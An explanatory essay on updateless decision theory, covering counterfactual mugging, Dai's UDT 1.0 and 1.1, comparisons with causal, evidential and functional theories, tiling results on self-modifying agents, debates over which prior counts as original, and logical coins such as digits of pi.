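# Updateless decision theory and which facts an agent should treat as unknown

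## What it means to choose without updating

Updateless decision theory is a family of proposals about how a rational agent should choose. On most theories of choice, an agent picks the act that looks best given everything it has learned. An updateless agent instead carries out the plan that looked best from an earlier or less informed standpoint, even when it can now see that departing from the plan would leave it better off. The idea took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presented a thought experiment in March, and Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) followed in August with a decision algorithm whose first worked example was Nesov's case. Dai's post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as *Timeline of decision theory* notes.

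Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and in the examples below one dollar counts as one unit of it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one in ten chance of winning 50 dollars, for example, has an expected utility of 5. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes some body of information into account. Updating means replacing those probabilities with ones conditional on what the agent has learned, and judging acts by the new ones. Someone who draws a card from a shuffled deck gives the ace of spades a probability of 1/52, then updates to 1/26 after glimpsing that the card is black. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each thing it might observe. "Umbrella if it rains, hat if it doesn't" is a policy, and so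 is "hat, whatever the weather".

### Counterfactual mugging

Omega, the usual name in this literature for a reliable predictor, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the 100 on tails. Omega is honest and can work out what the agent would have done in a case that never arose. Should the agent pay?

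After the toss, paying looks absurd because the coin has already landed on the side with no prize, so the agent would lose 100 dollars and get nothing. Nesov also rules out the usual reasons the payment might still be worthwhile. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. It learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it can't have signed a contract beforehand that would fine it for refusing. Finally, Nesov asks the reader to assume a deterministic coin, so the agent can't reason that a copy of itself in another branch of the universe is collecting the prize.

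Before the toss the same choice looks quite different. A policy of refusing earns nothing on either side of the coin. A policy of paying earns

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950.$$

The same act has an expected value of 4,950 dollars under the prior and minus 100 dollars once the agent knows how the coin fell, and both calculations are correct.

One reader of Nesov's post made the case for paying by describing what could happen if the coin had landed the other way. Omega tells the agent that it would have handed over 10,000 dollars, but that its simulation of the agent refused to pay. Anyone in that position would wish they were the kind of agent that pays. A second reader objected that the two sides are no longer equally probable, and that because the game isn't repeated, giving up 100 dollars now does nothing for the chance of getting 10,000 later. That is true, and an updateless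 agent agrees, but it pays anyway because it doesn't judge the payment by the probabilities it has now. An agent able to rewrite its own decision rule before the toss would choose a rule that pays, which is one of the main arguments for being updateless from the start.

### The two rules

Write $w$ for a possible world, meaning one full way things might turn out (here, heads or tails), $\pi$ for a policy, $P(w)$ for the prior probability of a world, and $U(w,\pi)$ for the utility of what happens in that world if the agent's policy is $\pi$. An updateless agent picks

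$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\,U(w,\pi),$$

where "arg max" stands for whichever option makes the sum largest. When it then observes something, $o$, it performs the act $\pi^*(o)$. An updateful agent waits until it has observed $o$ and picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{w} P(w \mid o)\,U(w,a).$$

After tails, $P(\text{heads} \mid \text{tails})$ is zero. The heads term drops out of the second sum and takes the 10,000 dollars with it.

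In most of life the two rules agree, and the reason is worth a few lines of algebra. Suppose that what happens in each world depends only on the act the agent actually performs there. Group the worlds by what the agent observes in them, and the updateless sum splits into one piece per observation:

$$\sum_{o} P(o)\Big[\sum_{w} P(w \mid o)\,U(w,\pi(o))\Big].$$

Each bracket is the updateful agent's sum, and it depends on the policy only through $\pi(o)$, the act for that observation. The best policy therefore maximizes each bracket separately, as the updateful agent does. The weight $P(o)$ does not affect which act is best.

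The rules lead to different choices only where the payoff after one observation depends on what the policy prescribes after another. Omega's prediction makes the payoff on heads depend on $\pi(\text{tails})$, but ordinary situations can create the same kind of dependence. *UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on turning updateless decision theory into something a computer could run, describes a man who plays the party game Werewolf and never answers questions about which side he is on. His silence gains him nothing when he is innocent. But his friends are good at spotting lies, and if he answered only when innocent, his silence would expose him in the games where he is the werewolf.

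### Dai's first version and its repair

Dai asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm, $S$, inside a computer. The algorithm receives a string $X$ that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output $Y$. Dai treats the world, too, as a program, one that calls $S$ at certain points in its run. To decide, the algorithm considers each possible output in turn and works out how the world-programs it cares about would run if $S$ answered $X$ in that way. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out as

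$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E).$$

Here $E$ is a complete history of how all the programs run, and $M$ gives the probability of that history if the algorithm were to answer $X$ with $Y$. Dai calls $M$ a "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it works. This is a large omission, because the agent has to form beliefs about what follows logically from its own algorithm returning one output rather than another.

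The formula still includes the worlds that $X$ has ruled out. $X$ only specifies the input for which the agent is choosing an output. A world whose course doesn't depend on that output adds the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.

Dai runs the mugging through this procedure with a starting balance of 100 dollars and heads as the losing side. Paying leaves 0 dollars on the losing side and 10,100 on the winning side, an average of 5,050. Refusing leaves 100 either way, so with a perfect predictor, paying is again better by 4,950 on average. Dai requires only that choosing to pay makes the prediction "will pay" sufficiently more likely, and with these amounts an increase of more than one percentage point is enough.

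This first version, now known as UDT 1.0, picks one act for the one observation received. Dai had assumed that acts chosen well this way would together form the best overall policy, but then found what looked like a counterexample. The problem appears with a machine that lights up red or blue, after which the agent presses button A or button B. A predictor works out which button the agent would have pressed under the other colour, and pays 100 dollars if the two answers differ. When an agent running UDT 1.0 sees red, the better button depends on which one it would press under blue. It has to settle that by the same reasoning, and seeing red gives it no reason to prefer A. If it breaks the tie in favour of A, it would have done the same under blue, so it wins nothing.

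Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, scores whole maps from observations to acts. In McAllister's notation, with $f$ for such a map,

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

There are four possible maps from colour to button. Two assign the same button to both colours and earn nothing, while the other two earn 100 dollars each. The agent chooses one of the good maps, say A for red and B for blue, by a calculation that doesn't use the colour of the light. After that, it looks at the light and presses the button the map assigns to that colour. Because the calculation is the same whichever colour is showing, the agent would have chosen the same map had the light been the other colour, so its acts under both colours follow a single map.

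*UDT1.01* describes the difference as a game among the agent's possible selves, one for each situation it might land in. They all want the same thing, but they can get stuck at a combination of moves that is worse than the best joint plan, even though no self can improve on it alone. UDT 1.1 picks the joint plan directly, but the number of plans to compare grows very quickly. With two possible observations and two acts at each step, ten steps already allow $2^{1023}$ plans.

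### An updateless agent still learns

Despite the name, an updateless agent uses evidence and can benefit from having it. Suppose the same machine has no predictor and pays 10 dollars for pressing A when the light is red or B when it is blue, with the colours equally likely. Judged from the prior, always pressing A has an expected value of 5 dollars, as does always pressing B, while pressing A for red and B for blue is worth 10. The updateless agent adopts that last policy, so it checks the light before pressing a button, as any other agent would.

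Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must give a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the colour drawn. The best map from past draws to predictions is the number of red balls left divided by the total number left: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red, 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same probabilities, even though no step of the algorithm updates anything.

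Dai's proposal was partly meant to stand in for Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory, which was then unpublished. Yudkowsky has objected to the misreading in similar terms. He says an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted in that branch of possibility, so it has no need to stay ignorant of anything. He allows one exception, for a world in which somebody specifically punishes the agent for having learned. Information can, however, hurt an updateful agent. If Omega asks for its answer before revealing the toss, the agent agrees to pay and expects to gain 4,950 dollars. If it sees the coin first, it refuses, and since Omega can predict this, it expects to gain nothing. It would therefore pay to avoid seeing the coin before answering.

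An updateless policy can also prescribe the same act whatever the agent sees, if that looks best from the prior. *UDT1.01* says "Observations are for locating yourself": what the agent learns can change what it does under its policy, but the agent doesn't use it to reconsider which policy was best.

### A separate dispute about causes

The question of whether an agent should update is easy to confuse with the question of how it should evaluate its options, which decision theorists were debating long before 2009. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best causal effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Functional decision theory, which is newer, has the agent choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies of the agent.

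*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates this dispute from the question of whether to update. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable, such as the agent's decision, and arrows for influence. A mechanised graph adds a second node for the rule that governs each variable. The decision therefore has a decision rule, and a prediction can depend on that rule. An updateful theory evaluates the decision and conditions on what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory evaluates the decision rule and doesn't condition. Both changes are necessary, because an agent that evaluates rules but still conditions on its observations will act like an updateful agent in nearly any reasonable problem.

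The other axis is how the agent computes expected utility. It can condition on its choice as evidence, or it can intervene, which means setting the choice by hand in a causal model and tracing what follows. The model may be physical, or it may be "logical", in which case all runs of the same code change together. Three problems show how the resulting six theories differ. In Newcomb's problem, a visible box holds 1,000 dollars, and a closed box holds a million if a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time predicted that the agent would take only the closed box. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the million is there if the predictor predicted that the agent would leave the thousand on seeing the million. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a program with the same source code. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but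 both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful causal | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
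| Updateless functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, a theory's choice depends only on whether it updates. All three updateful theories take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings of an updateful causal or evidential agent at $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent committed in advance to leaving the $1,000. In the twin's dilemma, updating makes no difference because each player makes a single decision with no observation to respond to. The causal theories defect and the rest cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues don't cover counterfactual mugging, but the same analysis should divide the theories there as it does in transparent Newcomb, because the agent observes the coin's fall and Omega's prediction depends on the agent's decision rule.

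Dai's own theory is harder to place on the first axis. MacDermott and colleagues report that Dai intends it as evidential, but they prefer to class it with functional decision theory. They grant that neither theory has a formal definition that would settle the matter. The classification makes little difference to which facts an agent should set aside.

### What the prior decides

The updateless rule has a $P$ in it, and so far that $P$ has been a fair coin. Let $p$ be the prior probability of heads, the side on which Omega pays out. Paying is the better policy when

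$$10{,}000\,p - 100\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{101}.$$

An agent that was 99.5 per cent sure of tails before the toss refuses to pay, but it is just as updateless as an agent that pays. The updateful agent fits the same inequality, with $p = 0$. One could say that it also judges from a standpoint, the one it occupies now.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of one half comes from. It comes from Omega, who said that the coin was fair. The agent learned this in the same conversation in which it learned that the coin had come up tails. The usual expected-value calculation uses the first fact and ignores the second, but nothing in the updateless rule requires treating them differently.

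The agent could also judge the choice from a time before it had heard of Omega. If such a game then had a probability of one in a billion, paying would be worth a billionth of 4,950 dollars, which is still more than nothing. Improbability alone therefore doesn't change the verdict, but rival possibilities can. A reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", equally trustworthy, which gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks for nothing. Suppose the agent will meet one or the other, No-mega with probability $q$. Paying Omega is then worth $4{,}950(1-q)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000q$, so paying is best only if $q$ is below 99/299, or about 33 per cent. (Another reader did the sum with stakes of 10 and 1 and got 9/29.) Some replied that a person standing in front of Omega can ignore No-mega. That is true of an updateful agent, but not of one that judges policies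 from before the meeting, because its willingness to pay Omega loses it 10,000 dollars in every world where No-mega turns up instead.

"Don't update", then, is an incomplete instruction until someone says on what. The scope of updatelessness is the set of facts an agent leaves out of account when it judges policies, and candidates for that set include facts of very different sorts:

- Observations reach the agent through its senses or in messages like Omega's, and the fall of the coin is the standard example.
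- Mathematical facts come from calculation, and an agent could go on treating the parity of some far digit of pi as an even bet after working the digit out.
- Indexical facts concern who, where or when the agent is, and the two most popular rules for reasoning about their probabilities are, as *Anthropic Decision Theory* points out, incompatible with each other.
- Possibilities that the agent had not yet thought of were never in its prior, so it has no old probability for them to go back to.
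- The agent's own values may shift as it learns and reflects, and it could go on scoring policies by what it used to want.

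## Updating on nothing: choosing from the original prior

At the widest scope, the agent treats every fact it will ever learn as unknown, so it always judges its policies by its original prior. This is roughly Dai's original theory. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that acts as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted, without having to think of them in advance. People have to foresee a situation to make a promise or contract about it, and the agent in Nesov's story can't foresee the one it faces.

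Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes that updateless agents also turn down unfair splits and resist simple blackmail. An updateful agent could accept this and reply that being irrational is sometimes beneficial. The more serious argument against updating is that an updateful agent would, by its own standards, prefer to be a different kind of agent.

### The self-modification argument

Suppose an updateful agent learns on Monday that Omega will toss its coin on Tuesday, and someone offers to rewrite the agent's decision rule so that it will pay. By Monday's probabilities the rewrite is worth 4,950 dollars, so the agent accepts. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a LessWrong post, concludes from this that "full updatelessness is forced by reflective consistency". An agent is reflectively consistent if it has no reason, by its own lights, to replace its own decision rule.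 Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Before the toss, an updateful agent would rewrite itself into one that pays.
2. An agent that would rewrite its decision rule because of the choices the rule leads to judges that rule to be mistaken.
3. A rational agent does not keep a rule that it judges to be mistaken.
4. What holds for the coin holds for any fact the agent might learn, since Omega could build a mugging on any of them.
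5. An agent that judges policies by a prior it never revises has no wish to rewrite itself, and no other agent is free of that wish in every case.

It follows that a rational agent updates on nothing.

Whether an updateful agent wants the rewrite (premise 1) depends on when the offer comes. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running the copy. According to the notes to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist accepts before the scan, because its choice will shape the copy, but declines afterward, because it can no longer affect the copy. An evidential decision theorist accepts at any time before it learns how the coin fell, provided it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Both decline once they know the result. The premise therefore holds on Monday, but it gives the agent a reason to be updateless only about things it has yet to learn, and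 a successor that is updateless only from the moment of rewriting would satisfy it.

Premise 2 fails as a general rule, because an agent can want to rewrite itself without admitting that its decision rule is mistaken. If Omega threatens everything an agent values unless it turns itself into some other agent, it will want to comply, though its old rule may have been fine. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives three less exotic cases. Someone who knows she will forget how a coin landed wants her later self to bet on the right side anyway. Someone who expects to stop caring about other people and start caring about money wants to restrict her future choices. An alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking wishes she were able to do that. Their problems lie in memory, values and willpower respectively, and none of them has found a flaw in her decision rule.

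A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests a narrower test, under which an agent is inconsistent if it regrets the decisions it will make after foreseeable changes in its beliefs that come from normal operation. Looking at a coin is normal operation, so the mugging still counts against the updateful agent. That agent can answer that the game is unfair. According to Arbital, an updateful agent considers a problem fair if its payoff depends only on what it does given the inputs it actually received, while an updateless agent also allows the payoff to depend on what it would have done given other inputs. Each side can call its own class of problems the fair one, but the argument against the updateful agent works only if the wider class is fair.

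Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, whom Meacham discusses, offer another reply to the charge. They argue that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability and not in the rule. On this view, the updateful agent only needs a way to bind itself, such as a lock for Tuesday's door. Meacham rejects this because an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in this one. The excuse would work if every rule did badly without binding, but some don't. His reply convincingly shows that the updateful agent's losses count against its rule, though he adds that a theory can have such a flaw and still be the best one overall.

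The demand that an agent drop a rule it once judged mistaken (premise 3) assumes that its verdict on Monday binds it on Tuesday. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern take up David Christensen's observation that people in a group can also do badly when their beliefs don't fit together, yet nobody thinks this obliges each of them to believe what the others do. They conclude that there is no general rational pressure for a person's earlier and later beliefs to agree, only pressure in particular cases. Their subject is belief, whereas the updateful agent's beliefs on Monday and Tuesday fit together and only its preferences clash. But the comparison still applies, because on Tuesday the agent can regard its Monday self as another person with different information, whose plans it is free to ignore.

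The commenter who made the self-modification argument cares about consistency for a cruder reason. They predict that an AI able to edit itself won't keep an inconsistent rule for long. That prediction can be true even if inconsistency is not a failure of reason.

The generalization from coins to all facts (premise 4) is sound as far as it concerns what Omega could do, but *Two Types of Updatelessness* finds a difference in what the agent gains. In some problems, choosing as its earlier self would have chosen is better for the agent in its actual situation. The post's example is a game in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it chooses, and ends up poorer because it does so. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to possible selves the agent no longer believes in, and its size "depends entirely on one's prior". One can build a decision theory that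 collects gains of the first kind but refuses to pay Omega. An agent using that theory would still accept Monday's rewrite, so the argument applies to it too, but the justification for paying has to come from the prior.

### When would an agent keep its own rule?

The remaining claim is that a fixed prior, and nothing else, removes an agent's every wish to rewrite itself (premise 5). A property of an agent "tiles" if an agent that has it would not want to remove it from its successors, including its own later self. Earlier work on tiling studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and was hindered by Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that weigh probabilities, where this obstacle doesn't arise. They call their results "mathematical sketches" and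 say that, to their knowledge, these are the first published tiling theorems for updateless decision theory.

In their model, a self-modifying act forces the agent to respond in a set way to certain observations. Each such act has a twin that looks the same from outside and changes nothing within, as when a robot only pretends to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. So for every policy $\pi$ that involves rewriting there is a policy $\text{eff}(\pi)$ that behaves identically and involves none. They then assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility under the agent's prior $p$:

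$$\text{eff}(\pi_1)=\text{eff}(\pi_2)\;\Rightarrow\; E_p(u\mid \pi_1)=E_p(u\mid \pi_2).$$

The theorem follows immediately for UDT 1.1, which picks a whole policy at once. Any policy that includes self-rewriting has exactly the same value as the corresponding policy without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues find this too easy. One calculation settles everything, so no earlier self has to trust a later one, whereas a realistic agent must think again when it reaches a new situation. They want a theorem in which the agent trusts its later self without being able to predict what that self will do. UDT 1.0 models this better, but its separate choices can be uncoordinated, as they were with the machine that lit up red or blue. An agent that foresaw such failures would want to become one that plans all its actions together.

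A theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume such traps away. One version does so outright, by supposing that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good act by act. The agent then trusts itself, as Demski and colleagues admit, only because they have assumed that it thinks its decisions good. Their main theorem uses five more specific assumptions:

- A self-modifying act changes the response to one other observation, and can't force further rewriting.
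- Forcing a later response is worth as much as leaving oneself alone and turning out to respond that way anyway.
- If the agent leaves the later act to be whichever one maximizes expected utility, it expects to do at least as well as with the best pair of acts it could name now.
- The agent is certain that the later act that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts this will produce.

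The proof shows that the agent has no reason to force its later self into a particular act. Forcing an act is no better than getting the best pair of acts, one now and one later. Getting that pair is no better than choosing well now and leaving the later self to choose by the same rule.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the best pair is strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The assumption that forced and unforced acts are worth the same is also stronger than it looks. If an agent treats its choices as evidence about other agents, deciding to rewrite itself today may be evidence of what other young agents decide, while making the same decision after a thousand years of thought may be evidence of what other old agents decide. The two acts could then differ in value even though the outward behaviour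 is the same.

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the chess-move assumption. It argues that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, it prefers rewriting by at most $\varepsilon$, and the error doesn't grow along the chain. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error then shrinks to zero. The argument requires either that what the agent does after one observation be probabilistically independent of what it does after the other, or that the agent commit itself to trying every combination of acts repeatedly, at an ever lower rate. It also still requires that rewriting alter only one response and that the predecessor and successor share a single system of probabilities. These claims were posted on a website and need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

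This gives the premise only limited support. The 2025 theorems give conditions under which an agent with a fixed prior is content to stay as it is, but they don't show that every other kind of agent would want to change. They also use one prior $p$ throughout, and don't require $p$ to be accurate or even sensible about the outside world. Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because its first beliefs, formed before it has had time to think, can be almost anything.

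### Which prior is the original one?

Two robots run the same updateless program, and Omega will toss a coin at noon. The factory switches on the first robot, Early, at eleven o'clock, and Early gives heads a probability of one half. The coin lands tails. At one o'clock the factory switches on the second robot, Late, and copies Late's initial beliefs from a news archive that reports the toss. Late therefore starts with a probability of 0.001 for heads, which allows for a misprint. Omega then asks each robot for 100 dollars on the usual terms.

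Early pays, since the policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars under its prior. For Late the same policy is worth

$$0.001 \times 10{,}000 - 0.999 \times 100 = -89.90,$$

so it refuses. Late hasn't updated on anything, because it never held any other probabilities. It would also turn down an offer to rewrite it as a payer, so it is as reflectively consistent as Early. Whether Late has made a mistake depends on what "original prior" means, and there are at least five candidates.

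| Source of the prior | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs when it was created | pays | refuses |
| Its beliefs just before the toss | pays | no answer, as Late did not exist |
| The probabilities stated in the problem | pays | pays |
| How much it cares about each possible world | pays, unless it cares over 100 times as much about tails | the same |
| An ideal distribution for a reasoner with no evidence | pays | pays |

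Anyone persuaded by the self-modification argument would naturally use the agent's beliefs at creation as the prior. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls choosing a policy from the agent's own prior the "trivial solution" to reflective consistency, since the agent already behaves as it would modify itself to behave. But the right answer to Omega then depends on when the agent was created.

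Going back only to the moment before the toss avoids that for Early, but it means updating on what the agent learned before then. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variant of the mugging. Omega picks a coin at random, with every degree of bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. Omega asks for 10 dollars if the real toss lands on the losing side, and the prize is 100 dollars. Suppose ten practice tosses all land on the losing side. The chance that the real toss loses too is now 11/12, and a simple bet at these stakes is worth taking only if that chance is below 10/11.

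If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those same ten tosses, the agent should refuse, whether it judges from its beliefs before the practice tosses or after them. In a second version, Omega awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice results it might have seen. An agent that judges from its beliefs just before the real toss still refuses, because paying costs it about 9 dollars in expectation and adds less than 1.50 dollars to its expected prize. An agent that judges from its beliefs before the practice tosses pays, because paying after this unlucky run also raises its chance of the prize after every other run it might have seen. The example partly answers the complaint that an updateless agent "in some senses, does not learn", as *Open-Minded Updatelessness* puts it, since in the first version such an agent uses the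 practice tosses exactly as an updateful agent would.

The probabilities stated in the problem may not be a neutral choice, because someone had to state them. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one participant proposes that the agent work out how Omega came to pick this bet, then wonders how far back to go, perhaps to the initial conditions of the universe. Another objects to using Omega's probabilities, arguing that nobody should give up 10 dollars in the real world for the sake of a million in a world they consider wildly improbable, merely because Omega thought it likely. That seems right for an agent with its own reasons to doubt Omega's figures. It also means that Late, who assigns heads a probability of 0.001, can't be persuaded to pay by being told that the coin was fair.

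The prior can also be read as a measure of how much the agent cares about each world, rather than as a set of beliefs. This reading is possible because the updateless rule uses $P(w)$ only multiplied by $U(w,\pi)$, so doubling a world's probability and halving all the utilities in it leaves every choice unchanged. Demski and colleagues offer a similar picture, in which the agent maximizes the total welfare of its possible selves and gives up 10 dollars in one world for a larger gain in another. This removes the oddity of acting on a probability one knows to be out of date. When Early learns that the coin fell tails, it learns where it is, but it gets no reason to care less about the self that saw heads. The drawback is that a prior can no longer be wrong, so we could not criticize Late's prior even if Late was built to care almost exclusively about tails worlds.

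The self-modification argument favours keeping whatever prior one has. Judged by its own prior, Late has no reason to switch to an ideal one, meaning the distribution a reasoner should have before any evidence, and an agent that did so would depart from the policy its original prior recommends. An ideal prior would allow the verdict many people will find most satisfying, that the archive should not inform Late's prior, but the self-modification argument does not support that verdict. Anyone who thinks Late should pay therefore needs a separate argument about which priors are reasonable.

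### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham came to a very similar rule from the academic debate about commitment, and his references include none of the LessWrong posts. He proposes that an agent do what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, had she been able to. Write $s$ for a complete strategy, $ic$ for the agent's initial credences (her degrees of belief) and $iu$ for her initial utilities. The "cohesive expected utility" of the strategy is

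$$\text{CoEU}(s)=\sum_{w} ic(w:s)\,iu(w),$$

and the agent performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes. The colon is a placeholder that a causal or an evidential theorist can fill in to taste. A strategy here takes the agent's current credences, utilities and options as its input, so what she has learned still affects what she does.

In a second version the agent uses her present utilities $u$ and, if she isn't sure what her initial credences were, averages over the possibilities, weighting each by her current credence $cr$ that it was the one she started with:

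$$\text{CoEU}_2(s)=\sum_{i} cr(ic_i)\sum_{w} ic_i(w:s)\,u(w).$$

Suppose Late began to suspect that the archive was a later addition, and assigned a 2 per cent probability to having started out like Early. Its averaged probability for heads would be about 0.011, just over the threshold of 1/101, so it would pay.

One objection to the rule is that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences. Meacham replies that this assumes the standard theory, which is the theory in dispute. He thinks the rule is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This defence is more modest than the argument from self-modification, and it means that the rule's odd results count against the rule. In transparent Newcomb, an agent following the evidential version leaves behind a thousand dollars she can see. The rule also requires the alcoholic to go to the bar, because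 the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink.

Meacham also asks what the initial credences are. He thinks it arbitrary to use the agent's first credences, since one might as well use her last. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she should have if she had no evidence, and mentions a related option, the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

In a footnote, Meacham discusses a case close to Late. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent's initial credences already include what is in the boxes. Even an evidential theorist who can bind herself then takes both boxes and ends up poor. Meacham doesn't count this against her theory, because she never expected to get rich by taking one. His own rule would give her the same advice on the first-credences reading, but not on the ur-prior reading, because what is in the boxes is evidence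 and has to be removed.

Objective Bayesians think there is one correct set of ur-priors for everybody, while subjective Bayesians allow different agents to start from different ones. On the subjective view, two agents with identical evidence could still give Omega different answers. An agent with no evidence about the world could also know a great deal of arithmetic. If Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent with flawless ur-priors might already know the result.

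## Treating mathematical facts as unknown

Nesov tried the substitution himself later in 2009. In his *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for 100 dollars because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid 10,000 dollars, but only to an agent that would hand over the 100 dollars on an even digit. The definition of pi determines the digit, but an agent that has never calculated it is still unsure what it is. Being unsure of something that already follows from what one knows is called logical uncertainty, and a mathematical fact that replaces the coin toss in this way is called a logical coin.

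### Before and after the calculation

An agent that hasn't done the calculation gives odd and even the same probability, so a policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars to it, exactly as with the toss. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, turns this into a programming task. An AI too slow to compute the millionth digit of pi must write a successor that can compute it and will meet Omega. The only feature of the successor that matters here is whether it pays. Deciding this amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all will accept, so it writes a successor that pays even if it finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

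One reader of that post described a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and has a combination one can get only by solving a mathematical problem. Until somebody solves it, ignorance of the contents and ignorance of the mathematics feel the same and last equally long. It is hard to see why an agent judging policies should set aside one kind of ignorance and not the other.

The case against paying starts from the fact that the digit could never have been odd. A coin that fell tails might have fallen heads, but a world in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd contains a contradiction, so no one could receive a prize there. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether an agent that knows that 2 + 2 = 4 should keep accepting bargains for the sake of its copies in worlds where the sum is 5. Interpreting the prior as a measure of how much the agent cares about each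 world doesn't help much here. One commenter calls it a type error to care about mathematical statements, because an agent cares about worlds and statements only describe them. Another, who leaned towards refusing to pay, points out that updateless reasoning normally assumes a fixed collection of possible worlds, and that an observation tells the agent where it is in that collection. A calculation can change the collection itself, and therefore the value of every policy.

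Nesov introduced the digit to attack the intuition that a coin could have gone either way but a mathematical truth could not. His original coin was deterministic, so given the laws of physics and the initial conditions, it could not have landed heads either. The cases still differ, because one can describe other initial conditions without contradiction, but not another digit. However, an agent that hasn't done the calculation can't see the contradiction, and the argument from the successor concerns only what that agent would do. The impossibility of the other digit therefore doesn't undermine the argument. This impossibility is a bigger problem for Omega, who has to say how the agent would have behaved in a contradictory case.

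### What Omega has to work out

With a physical coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails" and observe the output. An agent that computes the digit has no such input. Nesov considers the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so the agent can win the prize. Suppose its rule is to pay only if it computes that the digit is odd. Omega asks for money only on even digits, so this agent would never lose money. But if Omega simply predicted the agent's behaviour, it would predict that the agent pays, because the digit is odd. Nesov's Omega prevents this by editing the agent's code. It finds the part that tests for oddness, replaces the result with "false", and runs the altered program. The altered program keeps its money, so the agent gets no prize.

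A commenter asked Nesov whether he would also pay if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit, and how Omega would compute what someone does in a world where 0 is odd. The commenter then decided that even the 10,001st digit has no objective answer, because the result depends on the details of Omega's source code, and an agent that knew them would rewrite itself to get the result it wanted from Omega's calculation. On this view, no decision rule is reflectively consistent if such games count as a test. Nesov answered that the two cases differ in degree. An agent's knowledge of a far digit comes from one procedure that Omega can find and change, whereas nearly everything the agent knows is connected to whether 1 is even or odd.

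Dai suggested that an agent facing this Omega can't tell whether it is the original program or the altered copy. When it computes that the digit is odd, that result might come from the alteration, so it should act as though it didn't know whether the digit is odd. This gives the agent a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about impossible worlds.

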